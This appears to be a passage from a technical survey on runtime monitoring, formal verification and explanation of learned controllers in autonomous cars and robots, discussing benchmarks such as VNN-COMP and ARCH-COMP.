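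Missing a classifier's error is more dangerous than rejecting a correct answer. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using their knowledge of which test images were out-of-distribution, and they tried it on 54 combinations of data and network. Even when the out-of-distribution images showed objects the classifier had never learned, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. It did worse when the out-of-distribution images were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered. It also rejected correct answers. Doubling the brightness cut one classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

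Dario and colleagues measured the cost on a network that locates the runway in landing images. They combined three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. Another checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, and the third checked activation ranges. The network made an error on 20% of 2,212 test images, and the published rates give the following:

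| Monitor | Images rejected | Network errors caught | Rejected images that contained an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| Image appearance | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Activations | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would have given 20% in the last column, so on these images the appearance monitor did hardly better than chance, while the activation monitor was clearly informative. The three monitors together still rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system.

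Corrupting the images changed the ranking. With heavy noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The appearance monitor rejected every image, while the activation monitor caught only about one error in 17. With light noise, the appearance monitor again rejected nearly every image, although the network was still right on 68% of them. An input monitor is therefore good at detecting a broken camera, but is little help in predicting which ordinary images the network will misread.

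### Predicting failures instead of novelty

Checks on single frames can also miss errors that accumulate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes this point about robots whose prediction errors are correlated over time. For example, a car that steers slightly too far left in every frame can leave the road even though no single image or command looks abnormal.

Anomaly scores carry some information about danger on the road. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used an autoencoder to predict failures of simulated cars. It caught 77% of the failures at a false positive rate of 11%, with some warning signs appearing about six seconds before the failure. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between anomaly scores for traffic scenes and measures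 such as the time to collision. A more modest use of anomaly scores is to adjust the stated confidence of a separate safety prediction. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) found this helpful for four kinds of image anomaly.

If recorded failures are available, a monitor can learn from them. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained a small probe to predict from the internal activations of three driving systems whether a collision, a traffic violation or a departure from the route would occur within two seconds. They measured the area under the curve, which is how often a monitor gives a higher score to a random moment before a failure than to a random safe moment. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 for a monitor that checked whether successive plans were consistent and 0.50 to 0.68 for two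 that estimated risk from surrounding traffic.

The probe is still a weak trigger for a backup controller. With a threshold that allowed alarms on 5% of safe frames, it caught between 50% and 73% of failures. It warned of those failures an average of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead, but the braking car needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. The researchers had picked that threshold on the test routes. When they set the threshold beforehand, the consistency monitor caught more failures than the probe on one of the three systems, 60% against 44%.

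Lin and colleagues instead forecast the robustness value and widen the error bound whenever recent forecasts have missed too often. This keeps the long-run miss rate on target even when conditions change, but it does not guarantee accuracy at any particular moment. Their monitor also assumes error-free positions for the car and the obstacles, which a failing perception network does not provide.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a safety proof

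Another way to decide which departures matter is to check whether they violate the assumptions of a safety proof. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to monitor those assumptions and combine the results into a single measure of confidence that the proof applies.

They tried this on a version of Mountain Car with noisy sensors and two possible hills, one steeper than the other. The proof that the network reaches the top in time needed two assumptions:

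- The starting position and the sensor errors lie in a region for which the proof succeeded. The monitor simulates many candidate combinations, gives more weight to those that fit the observations, and reports the weight of those inside the region.
- The car moves as the model of the gentler hill predicts. The monitor tests whether any permitted setting of the model could have produced the last six observations.

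Each monitor needs to be calibrated so that, for example, an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.8. The researchers did this by fitting a curve to recorded outputs and outcomes.

The proof needs both assumptions to hold, so it is natural to multiply their confidences. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54. Averaging can mislead, since 1.0 and 0.1 average to 0.55 even though one assumption probably fails. If the assumptions are independent, the product is the exact probability that both hold. If they are dependent, it can be wrong. For example, when two assumptions each have confidence 0.5 but never hold together, the product is 0.25 and the true probability is zero.

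Two other methods learn how to combine the monitors from recordings of both. Logistic regression fits a weighted sum of their outputs, and a Bayesian method updates a confidence estimate at each step. Multiplying the outputs requires no such recordings, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

The second test used a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, sometimes with a stuck fin. The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. Calibration error is the average gap between the reported confidence and the observed frequency of safe outcomes.

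| Monitor | Mountain Car: area under curve | Mountain Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: area under curve | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State assumption only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model assumption only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
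| Bayesian | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove that the calibration error for safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Here e₁ bounds the probability that a run is safe although the model cannot produce it, e₂ bounds the probability that a run is safe although the assumptions fail, and e₃ is the combined monitor's calibration error for the assumptions. The approach differs most from novelty detection in e₂. When the assumptions failed, Mountain Car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%, so a correct alarm about the assumptions was usually also a correct alarm about danger.

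Ruling out overconfidence alone takes a simpler argument. The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as likely as the assumptions, and a monitor that never overestimates the probability of the assumptions never overestimates the probability of safety. Building such a monitor is harder. The researchers recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily, which made their product more cautious for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, the model monitor became more cautious on average but less so when it reported 90% or more, which is when an engineer would be most inclined to trust it. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning and not for the final decision about whether a system is safe.

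## Proving properties of the learned controller before deployment

A monitor that checks the assumptions of a safety proof is useful only if that proof exists. Engineers can attempt the proof before the machine runs, either for the network alone or for the whole feedback loop.

A proof about the network alone shows that inputs in one set never lead to outputs in another. For the braking car, it might show that the network always brakes at 4 m/s² or more when the obstacle is 26 to 30 m away. A proof about the closed loop shows that the car never hits the obstacle from any permitted start. The network property does not imply the closed-loop property, because a car that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s.

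### Bounding a network with two neurons

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose training produced this tiny controller, which uses only the distance d:

n₁ = ReLU(d − 25)
n₂ = ReLU(d − 27)
a = −8 + 2n₁ − 2n₂

It brakes at 8 m/s² when the obstacle is within 25 m, at 4 m/s² beyond 27 m, and somewhere between the two in the last stretch. For distances from 26 to 30 m, the command a therefore lies between −6 and −4. The simplest way to derive such limits from the weights is to pass intervals through the network:

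1. d − 25 lies between 1 and 5, so n₁ does too.
2. d − 27 lies between −1 and 3, so n₂ lies between 0 and 3.
3. The lowest possible a combines the smallest n₁ with the largest n₂, which gives −8 + 2 − 6 = −12. The highest combines the largest n₁ with the smallest n₂, which gives −8 + 10 − 0 = 2.

The interval from −12 to 2 contains every true output, but it is too loose to rule out full acceleration. It is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent. However, n₁ is 5 only at 30 m and n₂ is 0 only up to 27 m, so these values never occur together.

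Splitting the input range into four one-metre pieces tightens the limits to −6 and −2, which is enough to prove that the car always brakes. But a network with five inputs would need 4⁵ = 1,024 pieces at that resolution, and even a small colour image has 3,072 inputs.

A better method keeps each neuron as a straight-line function of the input. Here n₁ is exactly d − 25. The second neuron is never below d − 27 and never above 0.75(d − 26), the line that joins its values at 26 and 30 m. Substituting these gives

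a ≤ −8 + 2(d − 25) − 2(d − 27) = −4
a ≥ −8 + 2(d − 25) − 1.5(d − 26) = 0.5d − 19 ≥ −6

which is the true range, with no splitting at all. The choice of line matters, though. It is equally true that n₂ is never below 0, but using that line brings the upper limit back to 2.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses this idea. The tool adjusts the lines by gradient ascent until the bounds are as tight as it can make them. If they are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a given neuron's output is zero or positive. With 50 undecided neurons, there could be 2⁵⁰ cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids such growth in the worst case.

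### Following the car around the loop

To verify the closed loop, a tool bounds the network's command over all the states the car could be in, uses that to bound the states one cycle later, and repeats. The result is an estimate of the reachable set, the states the system can get to within a given time. The estimate must include every reachable state, though it may also include states the system can't reach.

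Suppose the car starts 26 to 30 m from the obstacle at exactly 20 m/s and the two-neuron network drives it. In the table, the spare distance is the distance left minus the stopping distance under full braking.

| Time | Distance bounds | Speed bounds | Least spare distance the bounds allow | True least spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 26.00 to 30.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
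| 0.1 s | 24.02 to 28.03 m | 19.4 to 19.6 m/s | 0.01 m | 0.51 m |
| 0.2 s | 22.08 to 26.13 m | 18.6 to 19.2 m/s | −0.96 m | 0.51 m |
| 0.3 s | 20.19 to 24.31 m | 17.8 to 18.6 m/s | −1.49 m | 0.51 m |

In reality the car always stops at least half a metre short, but after two cycles the bounds can no longer exclude a crash. The bounds on the network are exact at every step, and the error comes from storing distance and speed as separate intervals. This allows the shortest distance to be paired with the highest speed, although the car that started nearest braked hardest and is now the slowest. Splitting the starting range into eight half-metre pieces and following each separately proves the car safe, with about 25 cm to spare.

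Verisig, which Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues presented in 2019, was one of the first tools for verifying closed loops. It handles networks built from the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function σ that satisfies the differential equation dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ). Since the plant's motion also follows differential equations, Verisig rewrites the network in the same form so that an existing program for physical systems can analyze both.

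CROWN-Reach, a current alternative, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). A Taylor model expresses each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. Because the tool expresses both distance and speed in terms of the car's starting state, it preserves the relationship between them. It can also split the starting set and follow the pieces in parallel.

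### Barrier certificates

A reachability proof usually covers a fixed time, often a few seconds, while a barrier certificate can cover a run of any length. The certificate is a function whose zero level separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and the system can never cross that level. It is a proof about one controller, whereas the barrier functions used in safety filters restrict the commands of any controller.

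The function h = d − v²/16 works for the two-neuron network if the speed never exceeds 20 m/s. It is positive at every start in the table and negative whenever the car hits the obstacle while moving. When h is zero, the distance is at most 25 m, so the network brakes fully and h stops falling. With continuous control, the car can therefore never cross into negative h, and proving this doesn't require computing its trajectory.

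Finding such a function for a larger network is hard. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski, Ito and Deshmukh used simulation to guess one:

1. Simulate the system from randomly chosen starting states.
2. Use linear programming to find a function that decreases along the recorded runs.
3. Choose a level of that function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones.
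4. Ask an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, for any state that breaks the conditions of a certificate.

If the solver proves that no state violates the certificate's conditions, the certificate is valid everywhere, including in states that no simulation visited. A poor set of simulations may produce a bad candidate certificate, but it cannot make the final proof wrong. The demonstration used a simple model of a car steered along a path by a neural network.

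Later researchers trained neural networks as certificates and used neural network verifiers to check them. One set of problems in the 2026 competition combines a certificate, the controller and the plant's equations into a single network, for control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools settled all 12 problems, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six.

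A related set of 80 problems concerns the stability of a drone with six state variables. Two tools settled all of them, while the next best settled nine. The drone's equations of motion were replaced with a small network trained to approximate them, to make the problems easier to express. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and someone still has to bound how far the real drone's motion can differ from it.

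### How large a system can be verified

Network-only verification has become quite powerful. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied a lot with the kind of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
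| VGG16, image classification | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, image classification | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, where the original verification attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools have now solved every problem within a limit of 116 seconds each. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but harder to verify. For traffic signs, the tools found a counterexample in every problem they solved, so no tool proved any of those networks robust.

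Verifiers can have bugs too. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Some mistakes probably go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than the winner did. The proposers of those problems had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

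Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations to finite precision. Because of this rounding, a counterexample very close to the limit may count as a violation on one computer but not on another.

Closed-loop verification works on a much smaller scale. ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for verifying physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the controllers had at most 12 inputs. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, though one tool, JuliaReach, had become much faster.

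Some realistic tasks are now easy to verify. All four tools proved in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to slow. A quadrotor with 12 state variables was harder. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each uncertain variable to a hundredth of its width.

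No tool has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, although its equations of motion are linear and its network has only two hidden layers. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations look safe, but CORA's estimate of the reachable set "explodes over time", as its estimate for the braking car began to do. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting speeds half as large as the benchmark specifies. This proof and the quadrotor result are useful to an engineer who can restrict how the machine starts, but they do not cover the original task.

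Training can make a controller easier to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, the verifier CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states. It may therefore take less effort to train a new network than to wait for a better verifier.

### Why camera images are hard to specify

In all these closed-loop benchmarks, the controller receives a few numbers, such as distance and speed. If the input is a camera image instead, the requirement might be "whenever a stopped vehicle is 30 m ahead, estimate its distance to within 1 m". A verifier needs the permitted inputs as limits on pixel values, but nobody knows how to write down the set of all images that show a stopped vehicle 30 m away. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements are about objects and their relations in space and time,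 not pixels.

Most image benchmarks therefore test only whether the network gives the same answer when a particular picture changes slightly. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by 1/255 of its range. Another benchmark moves the camera, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof rules out some sudden errors on images very close to the original picture, but gives little evidence about how the network will handle a different vehicle or rain.

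One way to avoid the problem is to use a second network to generate the images. In a VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate agrees with the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

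This makes the requirement easy to write, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw snow, the result does not apply to snow. There is also no formal guarantee that a picture generated for 30 m looks like a vehicle at 30 m.

### What a proof leaves to runtime

Even a complete closed-loop proof depends on details of the model, such as the controller's timing. In the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation with the same network and pendulum because it models the controller as reacting continuously.

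Proofs also depend on assumptions about the controller's surroundings. The cruise control proof covers one particular slowing command for the car ahead, not an emergency stop. Assumption monitors can warn when a run violates these assumptions, but the machine then needs some other protection.

Musau's system does the reachability calculation at runtime instead of before deployment. It computes where the learned controller's current decision could take the machine, and uses a Simplex design to keep the machine safe. Reachability works well at runtime because a running car's state can be measured much more precisely than "between 26 and 30 m", and the overestimate has less time to grow over a short forecast.

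Engineers can still verify the monitor, the backup and the switch as ordinary software. The obstacle has been the labor involved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs have historically taken years of expert effort. With the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

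This should make verified monitors much more affordable, but the properties proved so far are modest for this purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB on a modelled computer. A monitor that never raised an alarm could have all of these properties. Engineers would also have to prove that the monitor raises an alarm whenever it should, and does so within the control cycle.

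Someone must first write those requirements correctly. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications. It found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the tasks, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. The heading-error formula for the taxiing aircraft had the same kind of fault.

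## Formal methods for explaining what an agent does

Even a controller with a correct safety proof can puzzle the people who work with it. A passenger may want to know why the car braked, and an engineer may want to know why no controller can meet a new requirement. Formal methods for answering such questions differ in what they change, but they all use a planner, solver or simulator to work out the consequences of the change.

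| Question | What the method changes | Built for |
|---|---|---|
| Why this plan? | the listener's model of the task | planners |
| Why this plan and not that one? | the plan | planners |
| Why can no controller meet this requirement? | the specification | synthesised robot controllers |
| Which inputs forced this output? | the inputs | trained networks |
| What rule is the policy following? | a candidate rule, until it fits the runs | trained networks and control software |
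| Which part of the run broke the requirement? | the part of the recorded run under consideration | any system with recorded signals |

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It uses an explicit model that lists each action's preconditions, effects and cost. A trained network has no such list, so methods built for planners do not directly apply to it.

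### Correcting the listener's model

People often find a plan strange because they are wrong about what the machine can do. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a correction of that mistake. In their example, a mobile robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. An observer who expects only three steps thinks the tucking is a waste of time. The observer doesn't know three facts:

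1. Moving requires a tucked arm, because the robot may otherwise topple over.
2. Moving requires a crouch.
3. Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The first fact alone is a sufficient explanation. Once the observer knows it, the robot's plan is the cheapest one in the observer's model too. If π is the robot's plan and M is the corrected model, the condition is

C(π, M) = C*(M)

where C(π, M) is the cost of the plan in that model and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan.

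This explanation can fail later if the observer learns the second fact but not the third, because the plan will then seem to lack a crouch. An explanation with both the second and third facts avoids this, because the plan then remains optimal whatever else the observer learns about the robot.

A program finds the shortest explanation by starting from the listener's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the plan becomes optimal. Every test requires solving a planning problem, and n differences allow 2ⁿ corrected models. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, the shortest explanations contained two or three of them. In a logistics task with five differences, they contained four or all five, so they were little or no shorter than a full list. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

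The method also assumes that the robot knows the listener's model and that the listener can work out the best plan. Both assumptions are doubtful for most people and most robots. The shortest explanation is also not always unique, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

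In a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a mock search-and-rescue task. First, 22 participants explained routes to a teammate who had an outdated map. Most of those told to use as little information as possible gave the shortest complete explanation, while most of the others listed every difference between the maps. Then 27 participants judged whether a robot's route was the best one. A large majority of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly.

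That result is weaker than it appears because it covers only people who asked for an explanation, and the study did not compare them with people who judged the same routes without one. The correct answer after an explanation was often that the route was optimal, so a participant who simply trusted the robot would also have scored well.

### Comparing the plan with the one the user expected

Someone who asks why a plan contains action A often has an alternative B in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) asked 15 people to question plans from three planning tasks. Of their 168 questions, 151 had the form "why A rather than B?", where B could mean leaving A out.

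Their method, which they first described in 2019, answers such a question by planning again:

1. Turn the question into a constraint. As *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) explains, "why A rather than B?" becomes a demand for a plan that contains B and not A.
2. Add the constraint to the model and run the same planner.
3. Show the user both plans, with their costs and differences.

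In a small warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry have to deliver two pallets. The planner has Jerry carry both, which takes 20 minutes. A user notices that Tom passes the shelf holding the second pallet and asks why Tom doesn't load it. If Tom did, the plan would take 23.5 minutes. A comparison of the two plans shows that Jerry, who has to deliver the first pallet to the same shelf, would have to wait next to it for 11 minutes until Tom was out of the way.

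A new plan can also meet the constraint in a pointless way. When a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner inserts that action and then has the robots continue as before, giving a 23-minute plan. Krarup and colleagues can require the action to contribute to a goal, but the planner then produces a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. Neither plan helps much if the user had a sensible use for shelf 4 in mind.

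Krarup and colleagues also timed the method on 840 randomly generated questions about problems from planning competitions. The planner failed to find a new plan within the time limit for 86 of the questions. For each problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the planning time. Some constraints led to better plans than the original, because they steered the search away from poor options. A user who asks "why not B?" may therefore discover that B is better. But a worse plan doesn't prove that B is a bad idea, because the planner may have missed a better plan that includes B.

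Twenty volunteers then used the system to understand the warehouse plan. All of them saw the alternative plans, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. Those who saw the highlighting typically chose "somewhat agree" when asked whether the explanations were satisfying, while the others were typically neutral. This is evidence that highlighting helps, but the study did not compare contrastive explanations with any other kind. It also measured satisfaction, which can be high even when people have misunderstood a plan. One participant still wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

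*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) recommends contrastive explanations partly because they are simpler than "a full causal analysis". They only require working out what would follow from the alternative. Engineers could do something similar for a learned controller by replacing one of its commands in a simulation and letting the controller continue. This would show where the other command leads, but not why the network produced its own, since the network has no list of costs for comparing the two.

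### Finding requirements that conflict

Sometimes a user needs to know why no plan or controller exists. Vasumathi Raman and Hadas Kress-Gazit studied this problem in 2012 and 2013 for robot controllers that a program synthesises from a temporal-logic specification. If the program reports only that synthesis failed, the user has to guess which of perhaps dozens of requirements to change. To narrow the search, Raman and Kress-Gazit look for a small part of the specification that is impossible to meet on its own.

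Suppose a delivery robot has to meet four requirements:

- A: keep returning to the kitchen.
- B: never enter the hallway.
- C: keep the camera on.
- D: move only through the doors on the map, where the hallway is the only way to the kitchen.

A program can find the conflict by leaving out one requirement at a time. The task is still impossible without C, so C is not needed for the conflict and stays out. Also leaving out any one of A, B or D makes the remaining requirements achievable. The explanation is therefore that A, B and D cannot all be met, and the user can repair the specification by giving up any one of them. A large specification may contain several such conflicts, so repairing one does not always make the task possible.

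In this example, no sequence of movements meets the requirements. In other cases one exists, but the environment can prevent it. If the robot may use the hallway but somebody can keep the kitchen door closed forever, the robot can reach the kitchen only with that person's cooperation. Adding the assumption that the door always opens again would make the task possible. An explanation of such a case has to include the environment's moves as well as the conflicting requirements. Raman and Kress-Gazit let the user explore this as a game, with the user choosing the robot's moves and the program countering them.

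The same reasoning can explain a shield's interventions. In the icy car-following game, the shield never lets the car drive because the vehicle ahead could slow twice in a row, and the car might then crash whatever it did. Computing the safe set already finds these moves, so this explanation needs no further search. It does not explain why the learned controller proposed the blocked command.

### Finding inputs that force an output

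For a trained network, a verifier can determine which inputs were enough to produce a particular output. Suppose a learned controller has three yes-or-no inputs, each written as 1 or 0. They record whether an obstacle is near, whether the car is fast, and whether a passenger has requested a stop. The network brakes if

near + fast + 2·stop ≥ 2

and all three inputs are now 1. The stop request is a sufficient explanation of the braking, because the car would brake whatever the other two inputs were. "Near" and "fast" together are also sufficient.

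Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, define such an explanation as a set E of inputs that satisfies

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = c

where v is the actual input, N is the network and c is its actual output. They call an explanation minimal if it stops being sufficient when any input is removed, and minimum if no other explanation is smaller. In the example, "near and fast" is minimal, but only "stop" is minimum.

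A simple procedure starts with all the inputs fixed and frees them one at a time. After each change, a verifier checks whether any values of the freed inputs could alter the output. If so, the procedure fixes the last input again and keeps it in the explanation. The result is always a minimal explanation, but which one depends on the order in which the inputs are freed. Freeing "stop" first leaves "near and fast", while freeing "near" and "fast" first leaves "stop".

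To find a minimum explanation, a program can first look for small sets of inputs that could change the output if they changed together. In the example, these are {near, stop} and {fast, stop}. Every sufficient explanation must contain at least one input from each set, because otherwise all the inputs in that set could vary and change the output. The smallest explanation that meets this condition is {stop}, which belongs to both sets.

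#### Explaining several steps

A controller's action affects its next input, so an explanation can use what is known about how inputs change over time. Suppose the car has slowed by the next step, so "fast" is now 0, but the network still brakes. If a stop request stays on once given, the request at the first step explains both actions, whereas explaining each step separately would list the request twice.

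One way to find such explanations is to join a copy of the network for each step and verify the copies together, but the checks quickly become too slow. Bassan and colleagues instead work forward through the run. Once they have fixed enough inputs to guarantee the earlier actions, they can check the next action with a single copy of the network.

The method for minimum explanations works backwards. It looks for input changes that could alter the action at one step, then checks whether the run could have reached those inputs. Some changes are possible only if earlier inputs also change, so the method adds those earlier inputs to the set. It discards changes that no run could produce, then makes the smallest selection as before.

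The experiments used two kinds of trained navigation controller. One moved around a grid, with eight inputs per step and runs of up to 14 steps. The other steered a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with nine inputs per step and runs of up to eight steps. The table gives averages for the runs that each method solved within three hours per step.

| Method | Grid: inputs in explanation | Grid: time | Grid: runs solved | TurtleBot: inputs in explanation | TurtleBot: time | TurtleBot: runs solved |
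|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest explanation for each step separately | 35 | 4 s | 98.3% | 17 | 77 s | 100% |
| Forward, minimal | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% | 6 | 764 s | 97.1% |
| Backward, minimum | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% | 5 | 267 s | 96.8% |

In one eight-step run on the grid, five of the 64 input values were enough to determine the robot's whole path. They gave part of its starting position and the reading from one obstacle sensor at the sixth step. A person can read an explanation that short. But the networks had only two layers of 8 or 32 neurons, and Bassan and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge.

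They also compared their results with LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that estimate how important each input is. Each tool was used to select as many inputs as the minimum explanation contained. The selected inputs were sufficient in 2% to 23% of cases for single steps, depending on the tool and the task, and in at most 2.1% of cases for longer runs. This is a hard test for LIME and SHAP, which are not designed to find sufficient sets and were allowed no extra inputs. Even so, the results show that engineers should not read a list of important inputs as a list of inputs that forced the decision.

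A sufficient explanation covers the controller's actions but not their consequences. It might establish that three sensor readings forced the car to accelerate without showing that the acceleration led to the crash. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) explain the crash itself by looking for obstacles sufficient to reproduce it. Bassan and colleagues did not test whether their explanations help people.

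### Extracting the rule behind a policy

Engineers can get a general rule, rather than an explanation of a single run, by training a decision tree to imitate the network. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, does this in rounds. It runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, adds these examples to the training data, and trains a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences. A decision tree is a series of simple tests, so existing solvers can often verify it more easily than the network.

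A decision tree with one test can approximate the two-neuron braking controller, which eases off from 8 to 4 m/s² between 25 and 27 m. The tree brakes at 8 m/s² if the distance is less than 26 m and at 4 m/s² otherwise. Its command matches the network's exactly outside the range from 25 to 27 m and differs by at most 2 m/s² inside it.

This small difference removes nearly all of the safety margin. A car that starts 26 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s stops 51 cm short of it under the network, but only 1 cm short under the tree. Both controllers are safe in this case, but a proof about one does not establish anything about the other. Engineers who want to rely on a proof about the tree should therefore use the tree to control the car. If the network stays in control, the tree only summarises its behaviour and can be wrong in the states that matter most for safety.

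Another approach describes the runs instead of the controller's commands. An engineer chooses a temporal-logic formula with a missing number, such as "always keep a gap of at least c metres", and a program finds the largest c that fits all the recorded runs. Under the two-neuron controller, cars that start at 28 m and 30 m stop 1.52 m and 2.53 m short, so c is 1.52. The run from 26 m violates this formula, and including it reduces c to 0.51.

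*Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2013), by Xiaoqing Jin and colleagues, describes a method for control software in general that alternates between fitting a formula and searching for a run that violates it. The resulting formula can reveal behavior that nobody specified. Because the method treats the controller and the plant as a single system, the formula doesn't show whether that behavior comes from the network or the physics. Even if the search finds no violation, the formula remains a conjecture unless a verifier proves it.

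### Locating a violation in a recorded run

After a failure, an engineer may have thousands of recorded values and a monitor's verdict that the run violated the specification. *Trace Diagnostics using Temporal Implicants* (Thomas Ferrère, Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic, 2015) presents a method for finding a small part of the recording that is enough to establish the violation, whatever the other values were.

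One reading of 1.8 m is enough to show a violation of "always keep a 2 m gap". For Mountain Car, the diagnosis must include every position up to the deadline, because reaching the hilltop at any step before then would have met the requirement. This correctly explains the verdict, but it does not help an engineer who wants to know which command to change.

CPSDebug, a tool by Ezio Bartocci and colleagues, also uses signals from inside the system. It learns properties that hold in successful runs and checks which of them the failed run violates. It groups the violations by time and location in the system, so an engineer can follow how the failure spread.

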